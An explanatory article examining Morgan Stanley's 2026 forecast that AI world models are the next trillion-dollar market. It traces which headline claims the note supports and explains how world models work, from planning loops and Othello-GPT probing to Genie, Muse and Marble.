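# Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecast that world models are AI's next trillion-dollar market

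## What Morgan Stanley said

In March 2026 Adam Jonas, an analyst at the American investment bank Morgan Stanley, wrote a research note for the bank's clients about world models. A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. The forecast, as it has circulated since, is that the large language models behind today's chatbots are near the peak of their gains and that world models will open AI's next trillion-dollar market. Some headlines put the opportunity at $10 trillion. The note does not appear to be public, and press accounts of it support much weaker claims than those in the headlines.

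A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, comparing each prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusting the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. This process produces both chatbots and the software agents that write and run code. In an April article on world models, Fortune (2026) described it as almost inexplicable that such a simple process, at a large enough scale, yields systems that can reason and program.

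Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the material world through a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Bank of America Institute uses "embodied AI" as a synonym. World models are relevant because a machine that moves has to deal with things that text describes only indirectly. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, O'Brien (2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li on the difference between language models, which learn the statistical patterns of text, and world models, which learn those of space and time, such as how an object responds to force.

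### Adam Jonas's move from cars to robots

Jonas made his name as a car analyst. According to his profile on Morgan Stanley's website, *Adam Jonas*, he started at the brokerage Dean Witter, where he covered industrial companies and the car industry, and he came to specialize in cars after Dean Witter merged with Morgan Stanley. Outside finance he was best known for his views on Tesla. He recommended the shares from 2012 until June 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he withdrew the recommendation a day after Tesla announced a $2.8 billion plan to buy SolarCity, another of Elon Musk's companies. By then a New York Times op-ed had called him a Tesla "cheerleader". He was recommending the shares again from September 2023.

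His interest in robots grew out of this work. In *Almost Human*, an episode of the bank's podcast, Jonas (2024) said that humanoid robots had reached a turning point over the previous eighteen months because of large language models and generative AI. Six months later, in a January 2025 note, his team emphasized visual data instead. *In the era of physical AI, a "visual data competition" will unfold* (2025), Longport's summary of the note, says that robots need visual data just as chatbots need text. The data would train vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. By March 2026, the bank considered the world model the missing piece.

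All three accounts predict the same outcome and differ only in the technology that leads to it. That change is understandable in a field that moves this fast, but it suggests that Jonas was confident about robots before he was confident about world models, and that he could stop believing in world models without losing his confidence in robots.

Jonas's job has shifted from carmakers to the field he is optimistic about. He was still head of global car research when he wrote about embodied AI for the bank's retail customers in *The robots are coming* (Jonas, 2025). Citing Barron's, Maliarenko reported in *$25 trillion in revenue* that Jonas had decided to turn from carmakers to embodied AI, and included Jonas's forecast for robot revenue in 2050. In December 2025 a colleague, Andrew Percoco, took over the Tesla coverage. A year later, 24/7 Wall St. described Jonas as a physical AI and robotics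 strategist in *Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas on why 2027 is the year physical AI* (2026).

### What a sell-side note is

Banks and brokers write sell-side research for the "buy side", the fund managers, pension funds and hedge funds that trade through them. These clients pay for it mainly through commissions on their trades, or in some arrangements through a separate research fee, and get the notes, the spreadsheets behind them and time on the phone with the analyst. Other people learn of a note when a journalist obtains it or when the bank reworks the material for a wider audience. The 2025 article by Jonas was one such reworking, published on the site of E*Trade, Morgan Stanley's brokerage for individual investors. It suggested that these investors look at robotics, hardware, data services and energy.

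Because the bank is paid this way, a note that gets clients calling and trading is worth more to it than one nobody opens, and clients decide whether to call long before anyone can know if the forecast was right. Humanoid robots drew so much interest that people were flooding Jonas with questions, according to LeVine's *Humanoid Robots Are Cool—but How Will Their Battery Problem Be Solved?*. A note can also move a share price. Tesla rose 2% on a Monday in March 2025 after Jonas restored it as the bank's top American car stock, arguing that AI and robotics could drive growth while the car business stumbled (Reuters' *Tesla rises 2% as Morgan Stanley backs AI, robotics efforts* (2025)).

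Nine months later, Percoco's first note on Tesla cut the rating to the equivalent of "hold", arguing that the price already reflected the company's ambitions in AI and robotics. The shares then stood at 210 times expected earnings, according to EVXL's *Morgan Stanley Downgrades Tesla Stock, Cites ‘Full Valuation’* (2025). The bank's view of robots was the same, but a different analyst was weighing it against the share price, which showed how much depends on the individual analyst.

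Banks also earn fees from the companies their analysts write about, by selling those companies' shares and bonds and advising on their takeovers. In 2003 Morgan Stanley and nine other firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle US regulators' charges that this business had tainted their research. US rules now keep bankers and analysts apart. Morgan Stanley mentions some of the restrictions on analysts in the small print of another report, Byrd and Weaver's *Research AI Rate of Change*. These restrictions come from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, and cover analysts' contacts with the companies they write about, their public appearances and their personal trading. The bank also asks investors to treat its research as "only a single factor" in a decision.

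These rules deal with conflicts of interest but do little about enthusiasm. Enthusiasm carries the least risk for an analyst when the forecast covers a whole technology, because such a forecast may take decades to fail. The world-models note is also an odd guide for investors, because both companies it profiles are private. Most clients could act on it only by buying shares in listed companies in the same field, such as Nvidia or Tesla.

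### The contents of the note

The Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn published the fullest public account, *Top funds in Silicon Valley collectively bet!*, on 23 March 2026. The article quotes one full sentence from Jonas, who wrote that AI is "moving beyond language" toward models that can understand, simulate and navigate the physical world.

Morgan Stanley argues that LLMs learn mostly from text and are good at text-based office work like coding, searching and writing. The physical world is harder for them because things in it keep moving in three dimensions and obey the laws of matter, heat, fluids and light. To predict what will happen in the next second, or what its own action will cause, a system has to keep a consistent picture of its surroundings and project it forward in time. In the bank's view, more text would not help, because the training material is not the problem.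 A world model is supposed to provide the missing ability by representing the surroundings internally, simulating how they change, and producing a different future for each action under consideration. Jonas's team calls this an "imagination engine" and sorts the existing systems into five kinds, some of which generate worlds to look at while others only use them for computation.

The team drew its evidence from what companies had already built or announced. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has run what the note calls "billions of miles" of virtual driving in a world model that builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The aim is to rehearse situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on real roads. Microsoft used its Muse model to make a playable version of *Quake II*, a shooting game from 1997. The model predicts every frame from the player's input, without a conventional game engine. Roblox,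 the games platform, has described research on its own world models, which would let people create and revise games in ordinary language.

These examples carry very different weight. Waymo uses its simulator in a working business, Microsoft's game is a demonstration, and Roblox has announced a research direction. Even the Waymo figure measures how much simulated driving the company has done, not how much that has improved its cars' driving.

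On games, the note draws on the work of Matt Cost, who covers the industry for the bank. Cost sees two long-run possibilities: today's large companies absorb AI into their existing tools, or a new way of making games displaces them. Models can already produce a playable world from a written request, which lends the second some support, but a commercial game needs more than a world. Cost expects engineers to solve the problems of speed and computing cost, and thinks delay and the systems that surround play will be harder. Determinism, memory and updates may be the hardest. A game has to respond in the same way to the same move, keep track of what the player did an hour ago, and allow its makers to change one rule without disturbing the others, all of which conventional software does routinely.

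Morgan Stanley's team sees two uses for world models in robotics. They can generate training data, which is slow and expensive to collect with real machines, and they can let a robot test a movement internally before making it. The team cites research in which robots that learned from generated data did about as well as robots that learned from real interaction, but it expects generated data to supplement real data in the near term, not replace it. One reason is that small changes in friction, caused by a slightly worn motor, a smoother surface or a stiff joint, can spoil a movement that worked in simulation.

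The two companies profiled take opposite approaches. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues founded in 2023, makes three-dimensional scenes that people can explore. Its product, Marble, came out in November 2025. It builds a scene from text, images, short videos or a rough 3D sketch, lets the user delete or alter objects, and exports the result to standard game engines and Nvidia's robot simulator. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded AMI Labs, which appeared in public only in March 2026. Its researchers want a model that predicts an abstract description of what comes next rather than individual pixels. Investors had put more than $1 billion into each company, but for AMI Labs the note could list only possible uses, including robotics, self-driving cars and smart glasses.

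Morgan Stanley's report is more cautious than the headlines about it. A good part of Wallstreetcn's account covers obstacles to world models, namely errors that build up over time, limited control, difficulty with scenes that have several independent actors, scarce robot data, and no agreed way to measure progress. Because of these obstacles, Morgan Stanley expects world models to spread first in digital content, where mistakes matter less, and only later in industries that need accurate physics.

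### Where the headline claims come from

According to the strongest of those headlines, Morgan Stanley says LLM gains are peaking. In Wallstreetcn's article, that claim appears in the summary at the top, which attributes to the bank the view that the "language dividend" of large models is reaching its peak, but not in the sentence from Jonas. The English text also shows clear signs of translation from Chinese, such as calling LeCun "Yang Likun" in places, a romanisation of his Chinese name. "Dividend" is a stock term in Chinese business writing for easy gains from a temporary advantage, so the phrase may well be an editor's gloss. Jonas did write that AI is moving beyond language, but this describes where developers are heading and would be true even if LLMs were improving faster than ever.

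Jonas's team may have believed that "LLMs are peaking", but others at Morgan Stanley thought the models were still improving, and peaking was not the bank's view. Fortune (2026) reported on 12 March, eleven days before Wallstreetcn's article, that the bank's analysts expected a "non-linear jump" in model capabilities to become evident between April and June. In *AI’s Next Big Leap*, on the bank's podcast on 28 April, Tom Wigg and Stephen Byrd (2026) discussed the accelerating pace of AI breakthroughs. Byrd works in research, but Wigg works in sales, and the bank warns that his views may differ from those of its research department. In *Mega Themes Converge to Outperform Markets*, Byrd calls the recent progress of large language models "a step-change in capability", alongside figures that show worldwide use rising from 6.4 trillion to 22.7 trillion tokens, or units of text, since January.

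Others had similar doubts about LLMs. O'Brien describes Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate at Brown University after more than seven years' work on language models to found a world-model company, Overworld. Castricato thought the fundamental research on LLMs was finished and only applications remained. His complaint was about a lack of interesting research problems, which is compatible with rising performance and sales. *The $100 Trillion Bet*, an investor's blog post on VC Cafe, goes further and claims a consensus among AI pioneers that LLMs are approaching a ceiling.

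The date is uncertain too. Some versions of the story place the forecast in April 2026, but Wallstreetcn described the note on 23 March. Since the note covers AMI Labs' public debut that month, Jonas's team must have finished it no more than a few weeks earlier. No separate April note from Morgan Stanley on world models has come to light. On 23 April, however, Lee and Keyserling (2026) wrote for Goldman Sachs, in *When AI Learns How the World Works*, that the next advances in AI may come from world models. Someone may have confused their piece with the Morgan Stanley note.

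Wallstreetcn's account contains no estimate of the size of the world-model market. No Morgan Stanley document that puts it at $10 trillion has surfaced, though one may exist, since most sell-side notes never become public. The bank has published large figures for related products. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* gives $5 trillion for humanoid robots by 2050, and Percoco and Hsiao (2026), in *Robotaxis’ $1 Trillion Opportunity*, give $1 trillion for robotaxis. These products may or may not contain a world model, so the figures are not forecasts for world models.

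Jonas wrote that AI is moving beyond language. Wallstreetcn, summarising him, wrote that the gains from language are near their peak. No one has yet produced a document by Jonas that forecasts a trillion-dollar market for world models or gives the $10 trillion figure, so both claims can be attributed only to headline writers.

### The argument in five premises

The full forecast still deserves a hearing, because plenty of investors and founders hold something like it, whoever first put the pieces together. Laid out as an argument, it has five premises:

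1. The gains from LLMs are peaking.
2. Physical tasks need what world models supply.
3. World models will become accurate enough to do those tasks.
4. The physical economy offers a market of this size.
5. The revenue will go to world models.

Morgan Stanley concludes from these premises that world models are AI's next trillion-dollar market. Without any one of them, the conclusion fails or has to be reduced to a less interesting claim.

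If LLMs keep improving, world models might still sell well, but as a smaller business alongside LLMs rather than the "next" one to succeed them. Better language models might also take over some of the planning that robots need. If robots and cars can learn their work directly from examples, without predicting the consequences of each action, buyers have little reason to want a world model, however good. If they do need one, that need will go unmet as long as the predictions stay unreliable beyond a few minutes. Even a technology that works could serve a modest market. Factories, warehouses and roads account for a lot of spending, but most of it already goes to wages, steel and fuel, and a software supplier can hope for only part of the total.

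The last premise is the easiest to overlook. World models would earn only part of a trillion dollars in robot sales, because that money is divided among the companies that make the robots' bodies, chips, batteries and software, including the world model.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubt about each adds up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The 80% is only an illustration, and it is fairly generous for claims about technology and markets years ahead.

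The public part of Jonas's note supports some of the five claims better than others. Jonas argues directly for the need for world models and offers both encouragement and warnings about their accuracy. The peak of LLMs appears only in an editor's paraphrase, and there is no support for the size of the market. The best example in the note raises a difficulty about who gets the revenue. Waymo and Google DeepMind both belong to Alphabet, so when Waymo drives its virtual miles in a model built on DeepMind's Genie 3, one part of Alphabet is using another's work, and no outside customer has bought a world model.

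## What a world model is

In the narrow technical sense, a world model is a program that has learned from data how an environment responds to actions. For example, given the state of a kitchen table and a push of a certain strength, it gives the probability of each possible result. Companies and researchers also use the term more loosely, for almost any AI system that deals with space or motion. A premise of the forecast can therefore be true of one kind of "world model" but not another.

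### The definition

A world model in this narrow sense has an encoder, a transition model and often a decoder. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation. The transition model takes that state and an action and gives the probabilities of what comes next. The decoder turns a state back into an image so that a person can look at the prediction, and is unnecessary if only a computer will use it.

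The formula for the transition model is:

p(next state | state, action)

Technical papers write a world model's prediction as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which *Medical world models* (2026) gives as the core of the definition. It means the probability (p) of each possible next state (sₜ₊₁), given (the vertical bar) the present state (sₜ) and the action (aₜ). The present state is the situation now, the action is what the robot, car or player does, and the next state is the situation one time step (t) later, perhaps a fraction of a second. Researchers call such a prediction action-conditioned because it depends on which action the agent takes.

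*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "state": the true state of the environment, which no camera shows in full, and the latent representation, the compressed description that the encoder produces. A single photograph does not reveal whether a glass is moving, so many encoders work from a history of images and past actions. A representation can leave out many details and still be what Zhu calls "control-sufficient", meaning that an agent working from it alone can do as well as one that has the entire history. A representation for pushing a glass needs to include the glass's position, speed and weight but can omit the pattern on the tablecloth.

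The training data consist of what the camera showed, what action followed and what the camera showed next. Developers adjust the model to raise the probability it gives to what happened. When they train the encoder and the transition model together, the encoder can learn to turn every image into the same list of numbers, which makes the next state perfectly predictable but the model useless. To prevent this collapse, some developers make the decoder rebuild the original image from the state, while others add a mathematical penalty that keeps the lists for different images apart.

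### Planning with a world model

A robot can use a world model to try out actions before taking one. The procedure is a loop:

1. The encoder turns the latest camera image into a state.
2. The planning program proposes many possible sequences of actions.
3. The transition model rolls each sequence out: it predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout.
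4. The program scores each rollout, for example by how close its final state comes to the goal.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and discards the rest.
6. The camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

Zhu writes the goal of the search as minimising E[dist(final state, goal state)]. "Dist" is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, and E is the average over the outcomes the model predicts, weighted by their probabilities. The system plans ten actions but carries out only the first, because the later ones depend on predictions made from other predictions, and a new image replaces those with an observation. Engineers call this method model predictive control. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, adds guardrail costs to the score, which penalise dangerous states whatever the task is.

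Suppose a robot must push a glass 8 cm towards the edge of a table, and the edge is 10 cm away. The model predicts that a certain push will move the glass exactly 8 cm, so this push gets the best score. But the table is slightly wet, and the glass slides 30% further than predicted. It travels 8 × 1.3 = 10.4 cm and falls. Any overshoot above 25% would have had the same result.

A model that gives probabilities can allow for this. It might give the normal slide a 90% chance and the longer slide on a wet table a 10% chance. If the score counts only the distance from the target, the 8 cm push is still better, with an average miss of 0.24 cm (10% of 2.4 cm). A gentler push of 7.5 cm misses by 0.5 cm normally and by 1.75 cm on a wet table, which averages about 0.63 cm. But if a guardrail cost counts a fall as a miss of 100 cm, the average miss for the 8 cm push rises to 10 cm. The gentler push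 is then the better choice, because it moves the glass at most 9.75 cm and doesn't knock it off the table.

Shorter pushes also help. If the robot first aims to move the glass 4 cm, the glass slides 5.2 cm, and the next image shows its new position. The robot then aims for the remaining 2.8 cm, and the glass slides 3.64 cm and stops at 8.84 cm, which is too far but still on the table. This works only because the robot gets a new image between pushes. With a single hard push, the glass would fall off the table before the next image arrived.

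### Where the idea comes from

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a mental "small-scale model" of reality and use it to test actions before taking them. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives the example of someone reasoning through a bridge design before building it. Engineers reached a similar idea through mathematics. LeCun traces planning with a model back to a 1962 procedure in optimal control, the theory of steering a system towards a goal while minimizing a quantity such as time or fuel. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton created Dyna, a program that learned a model of its environment by acting in it and used the model to plan.

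The current use of the term goes back to *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Odyssey, a company that develops world models, credits the paper with the standard definition in its essay *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*. Ha and Schmidhuber's program compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers and learned to predict the next list. In one game, the part that chose the moves learned to play using only these predictions, then played the real game successfully.

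Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach in the Dreamer agents, starting in 2019. Dreamer trains on rollouts from its world model until it has a good policy, a rule that maps each situation directly to an action, so it doesn't need to search for a plan at every step. This moves most of the computing from acting to training. The risk is that a policy trained on the model's predictions also picks up the model's errors.

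### Similar technologies

A text-to-video generator is the product most easily confused with a world model. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) distinguishes the two by their inputs. A video generator takes a written request, such as one for a person walking, while an interactive world model takes an action, such as a player turning left, and generates the next frame in response.

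A video generator that doesn't take actions as input is a hard case for the definition. It must have learned a good deal about how things move, but it estimates p(next image | earlier images), which doesn't include actions. Zhu points out that such a model averages over whatever people happened to do in the training videos. Given a picture of a hand beside a glass, it may generate a convincing push, but it can't be used to compare a push of 8 cm with one of 7.5 cm. It is better described as good raw material for a world model. Developers can train a second model to infer which action connects two frames, but this requires some recordings with labelled actions, and a robot may be unable to bring about some of the futures in a generated video.

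Physics engines, the programs used in video games and engineering simulations, fit the formula better than many products sold as world models, because they calculate the next state from the present state and an action. But engineers write an engine's rules for gravity, collisions and light by hand, whereas a world model learns its rules from data. A world model can learn things that are hard to write down, such as how a towel folds, but the rules it learns may be wrong. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) also notes that many systems fit the formula without doing what a world model does.

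The vision-language-action models (VLAs) that Jonas's team wrote about in 2025 estimate p(action | images, instruction). They choose a robot's actions but don't predict the results. VLAs and world models have begun to merge. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, which learned to predict future video frames during training but skips that step when it controls a robot, and performs about as well as systems that keep it. Its training used a world model, but it's debatable whether Fast-WAM still contains one when it skips the prediction.

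An LLM fits the formula trivially. The text so far is the state, adding a word is the action, and the longer text is the next state, but the only "world" here is the text. LLMs can also model things outside the text, because much of what people write describes actions and their consequences. Zhu cites several projects that trained LLMs to predict how a web page will change after a click, so that a software agent can plan its next steps. Those LLMs are world models of websites. It is harder to tell what an LLM has learned about an environment it wasn't trained to predict.

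### What models learn from prediction alone

Board games provide a clean test because researchers know the true state exactly. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them all, so one move can change many squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet it learned to continue games legally. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested it again and found that the model predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%.

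The researchers used probes to test whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. A probe is a small program trained to read one fact, such as the colour of the disc on a given square, from the numbers the model computes internally. Nonlinear probes, which can combine those numbers in complicated ways, were 88% to 98% accurate. Linear probes, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, were 76% to 79% accurate.

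*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this gap raised a doubt, since a powerful probe might be working out the board for itself instead of reading it from the model. The best evidence against this came from editing the model's internal board. When the researchers changed it, for instance by flipping one disc, the model went on to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work found that linear probes also do well if they label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the model had represented the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

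The finding has held up in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models learned very similar features of the board. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) extends the result to chess and to ordinary games, whereas the original study relied on randomly generated ones. By the narrow definition, Othello-GPT arguably contains a world model, though of a world with only 64 squares and a handful of rules. It turns a history of moves into a state and updates that state correctly with each further move.

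A representation may also be good enough for one task and poor for others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving trained models new tasks with only a few examples. A model trained on the board game Othello, for instance, should use its knowledge of the board in a new task if it has learned the board properly. When the researchers retrained an Othello model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board matched those on the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. They also measured whether models treat two games that lead to the same board alike, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer (the type of network behind most LLMs) scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without that training. Other types of network scored higher after the training.

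In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. These predictions were poor. The team searched for a formula to describe them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. An otherwise similar test on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

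*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the experiment presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the model more robust. When their transformer received the last 100 positions as input, it represented the shape of the orbit's ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, and continued the curve. When it received only the last two, it represented the gravitational force almost exactly.

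So the architecture can learn gravity, but the researchers had to set it up in a way that made this likely, and they chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also used probes to look for the force and did not repeat Vafa's test on new tasks. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) criticizes that test, arguing that retraining a model can corrupt the physics it had learned. The most telling result for robotics may be that the curve-fitting version predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented the force. Accurate predictions in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence that a model will work in unfamiliar ones. For example, a model that perfectly predicts how glasses slide on dry tables could still be wrong about a wet one.

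### Three definitions and what depends on them

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "world model." A June 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, found the term applied to everything from planning systems to generators of realistic video. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that papers can report strong progress under one definition that can't be compared with progress under another. Three definitions are especially relevant to the forecast, and two of them come from founders of the companies that Morgan Stanley profiled.

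Fei-Fei Li's definition is the broadest. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), her essay for World Labs, the company she co-founded, starts from a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial view of the result. She sorts systems by the part of the loop they produce. Renderers produce images, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. A text-to-video generator is a renderer and a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a planner, so both count as world models.

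LeCun defines a world model much more narrowly, as a causal model that takes an observation and an intervention and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation, ignoring detail that doesn't matter. His slides also list what world models "should not be": simulators, digital twins (detailed virtual copies of real systems), generative models and video generators. The word "should" makes this partly a recommendation about how to build them. Taken strictly, the list would exclude even Dreamer, which learns partly by reconstructing images.

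The Stanford brief falls between the two, and is not entirely consistent. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a world model has to represent an environment internally and forecast what an action will do to it. They then adopt the three categories of Li, who is one of the brief's authors, and these include renderers that produce images from a written prompt. Applied to the systems discussed above, the definitions give different answers:

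| System | World Labs | LeCun | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video generator | Yes, a renderer | No | Not by the definition, but yes by the categories |
| Hand-written physics engine | Yes, a simulator | No | No, because engineers wrote the rules |
| VLA with no prediction step | Yes, a planner | No | Not by the definition, but yes by the categories |
| Learned, action-conditioned predictor of abstract states | Yes, as part of a planner | Yes | Yes |

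The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects to both founders' views in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). It argues that Li's categories classify a system's outputs without defining the model inside it. It also argues, against LeCun, that rebuilding an image is a useful check on what the compressed description has lost. Commercial interest may also influence the founders' definitions, since Li's covers the 3D scenes that World Labs makes and LeCun's favours the architecture that AMI Labs is developing.

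The choice of definition changes what the forecast claims. If VLAs are world models, the premise that physical tasks need world models is close to trivial, because any robot that chooses its own movements has one. Under LeCun's definition, the premise could turn out to be false. The accuracy premise changes as well. Zhang and colleagues would judge a renderer for concept art by how convincing its output looks. They would require correct geometry and physics from a simulator used to plan infrastructure, and would require a planner that controls a robot to be tested repeatedly in real conditions.

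The size of the market depends mostly on how "world model" is defined. Li's essay cites Nvidia's estimate that the market its Omniverse platform addresses is worth more than a trillion dollars, but Omniverse already runs conventional simulations of factories and cities, which specialists build by hand. That market counts as one for world models only under Li's definition. Morgan Stanley's five kinds are also closer to her usage than to LeCun's, since they include systems that generate worlds for people to look at. But the bank's argument about robots is about predicting the consequences of actions, which many systems in the broad category can't do.

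## Five kinds of world model and how they work

Morgan Stanley's note sorts world models into five kinds. One lets a player act inside a generated video, another builds 3D scenes, a third predicts abstract representations without producing pictures, a fourth predicts how a real scene will continue, and a fifth turns a simulator's output into realistic training data. According to Wallstreetcn, Jonas's team expected the boundaries between these kinds to blur. That has happened since March 2026.

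The five kinds are easier to compare using the same scene, in which a hand nudges a cup over the edge of a kitchen table 75 cm high. Ignoring air resistance, the cup takes √(2 × 0.75 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.39 seconds to fall, or about nine frames of video at 24 frames a second. It has dropped 0.9 cm after one frame, 3.4 cm after two and 7.7 cm after three. It may or may not break when it hits the floor.

### Interactive models: Genie and Muse

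An interactive, action-conditioned model works like a video game with no game program behind it. The player presses a key, and the model generates the next frame from that key and the frames before it. Google DeepMind's Genie line is the best-known example, and its first version is the most fully described. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) gathered 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges, and kept 6.8 million of them, about 30,000 hours of play. The clips were only 160 by 90 pixels, at ten frames a second, and had no record of which buttons the players had pressed.

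A model that responds to buttons needs examples of what buttons do, so Bruce and colleagues trained a network to infer the actions from video. It receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs a code for the change between them. A second network then tries to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and that code alone. There are only eight possible codes, so each carries at most three bits of information (2³ = 8). That is far too little to describe a picture, so the first network learns to use the codes for the changes that help most in rebuilding the frame, such as the character jumping. The codes have no labels, so a new player has to try them out, but Bruce and colleagues found that each one kept its meaning from scene to scene.

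Once trained, Genie generates a frame in four steps:

1. A tokenizer, a network that compresses video, turns each past frame into a grid of tokens. Each token is one of 1,024 possible codes for a small patch of the picture.
2. The player chooses one of the eight action codes.
3. The dynamics model, a transformer with 10.1 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), takes the past tokens and the actions and predicts the tokens of the next frame. It fills in the grid over 25 passes.
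4. The tokenizer's decoder turns the tokens into a picture, and the new frame joins the history for the next prediction.

To train the dynamics model, the researchers hid a random share of the tokens, between half and all of them, and penalised the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. They also checked that the actions had an effect by generating one clip with the action codes inferred from a real video and another with random codes, then comparing both with the original. If the two clips had been equally close to the original, the choice of action would have made no difference.

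Genie 2 moved to three dimensions and to a different method, latent diffusion. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder that compresses each frame into a grid of continuous numbers. To generate the next frame, the model starts with a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the past frames and the player's key press. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the key's effect by comparing predictions made with and without the key press and exaggerating the difference. Starting from a single picture, the model kept a world consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Different keys produced different futures from the same starting frame.

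Genie 3 ran in real time at 720p and 24 frames a second, which left about 42 milliseconds per frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) point out in *Genie 3* that the model must also take account of everything it has generated so far. If a player returns to a place after a minute, the model must refer back to frames from a minute earlier. Users could trigger events by typing, such as a change in the weather, but an agent inside the world could itself do little beyond moving around.

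In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a version of Genie with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, cites The Verge for a limit of two minutes, twice that of the trial version of Genie 3. Either figure is below the "few minutes" that Google DeepMind gave for Genie 3 as a research system, so the progress has been in realism, sound and control, not length. The product page doesn't give the training data, resolution or frame rate, all of which the first Genie's developers published.

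Genie 4 also depends on language models. 虎嗅网 reports that the team calls it a "hybrid world model", in which Genie generates the sound and pictures while a Gemini model plans what should happen. In the article's example, a stove catches fire, which should lead to smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting. A model that only continues the picture may lose track of that sequence. This is awkward for a forecast that world models come "next" after LLMs, since one of the most advanced world models uses an LLM to keep cause and effect in order.

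Microsoft's Muse had better training data than the first Genie because Microsoft owned the game. Its researchers trained the original model on about seven years' worth of play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online fighting game, including the players' controller inputs. The transformer treated frames and controller inputs as one sequence of tokens and predicted both, so it could generate what a player might do as well as what the game would show. The *Quake II* version of April 2025 needed only about a week of recordings from one level. It ran at 640 by 360 pixels and a little over ten frames a second. Its input was the last 0.9 seconds of play, so it had no record of anything that had been out of view for longer.

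For the falling cup, Genie 4 would output about nine frames and the sound of breaking china. A Genie researcher interviewed in Google's *Ask a Techspert* gives a similar example in which a player bumps into a ball and it rolls away. The player could also replay the cup scene and leave the cup alone. But the output doesn't include the cup's height or speed, and the cup falls correctly only if the model learned from its videos that a falling object moves farther with each frame.

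### 3D scenes: Marble

World Labs' Marble produces 3D scenes that a user can film from any position. entropytown's *Why Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and DeepMind Are All Betting* (2025) describes them as scenes that people walk through in a web browser. Marble stores them mainly as Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged coloured blobs that often number in the millions. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, colour and transparency.

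To draw a view, the browser works out where each blob falls on the screen and blends the blobs from front to back. If the nearest blob at some pixel is part of the cup and 80% opaque, and the one behind it is part of the wall and fully opaque, the pixel's colour is 0.8 × cup + 0.2 × wall. When the camera moves, the blobs' places on the screen change, but the list of blobs does not. If the viewer walks from two metres away to one, the cup doubles in width on the screen. If the viewer turns away for an hour and comes back, the cup is in exactly the same spot because the list hasn't changed.

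Genie has no such list, so its consistency depends on the model using its earlier frames correctly every time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency an emergent capability, meaning that nobody programmed it. They argue that methods such as Gaussian splatting need an explicit 3D representation, and that worlds made frame by frame are more dynamic. Both points are fair, since Marble keeps its worlds permanent by making them static.

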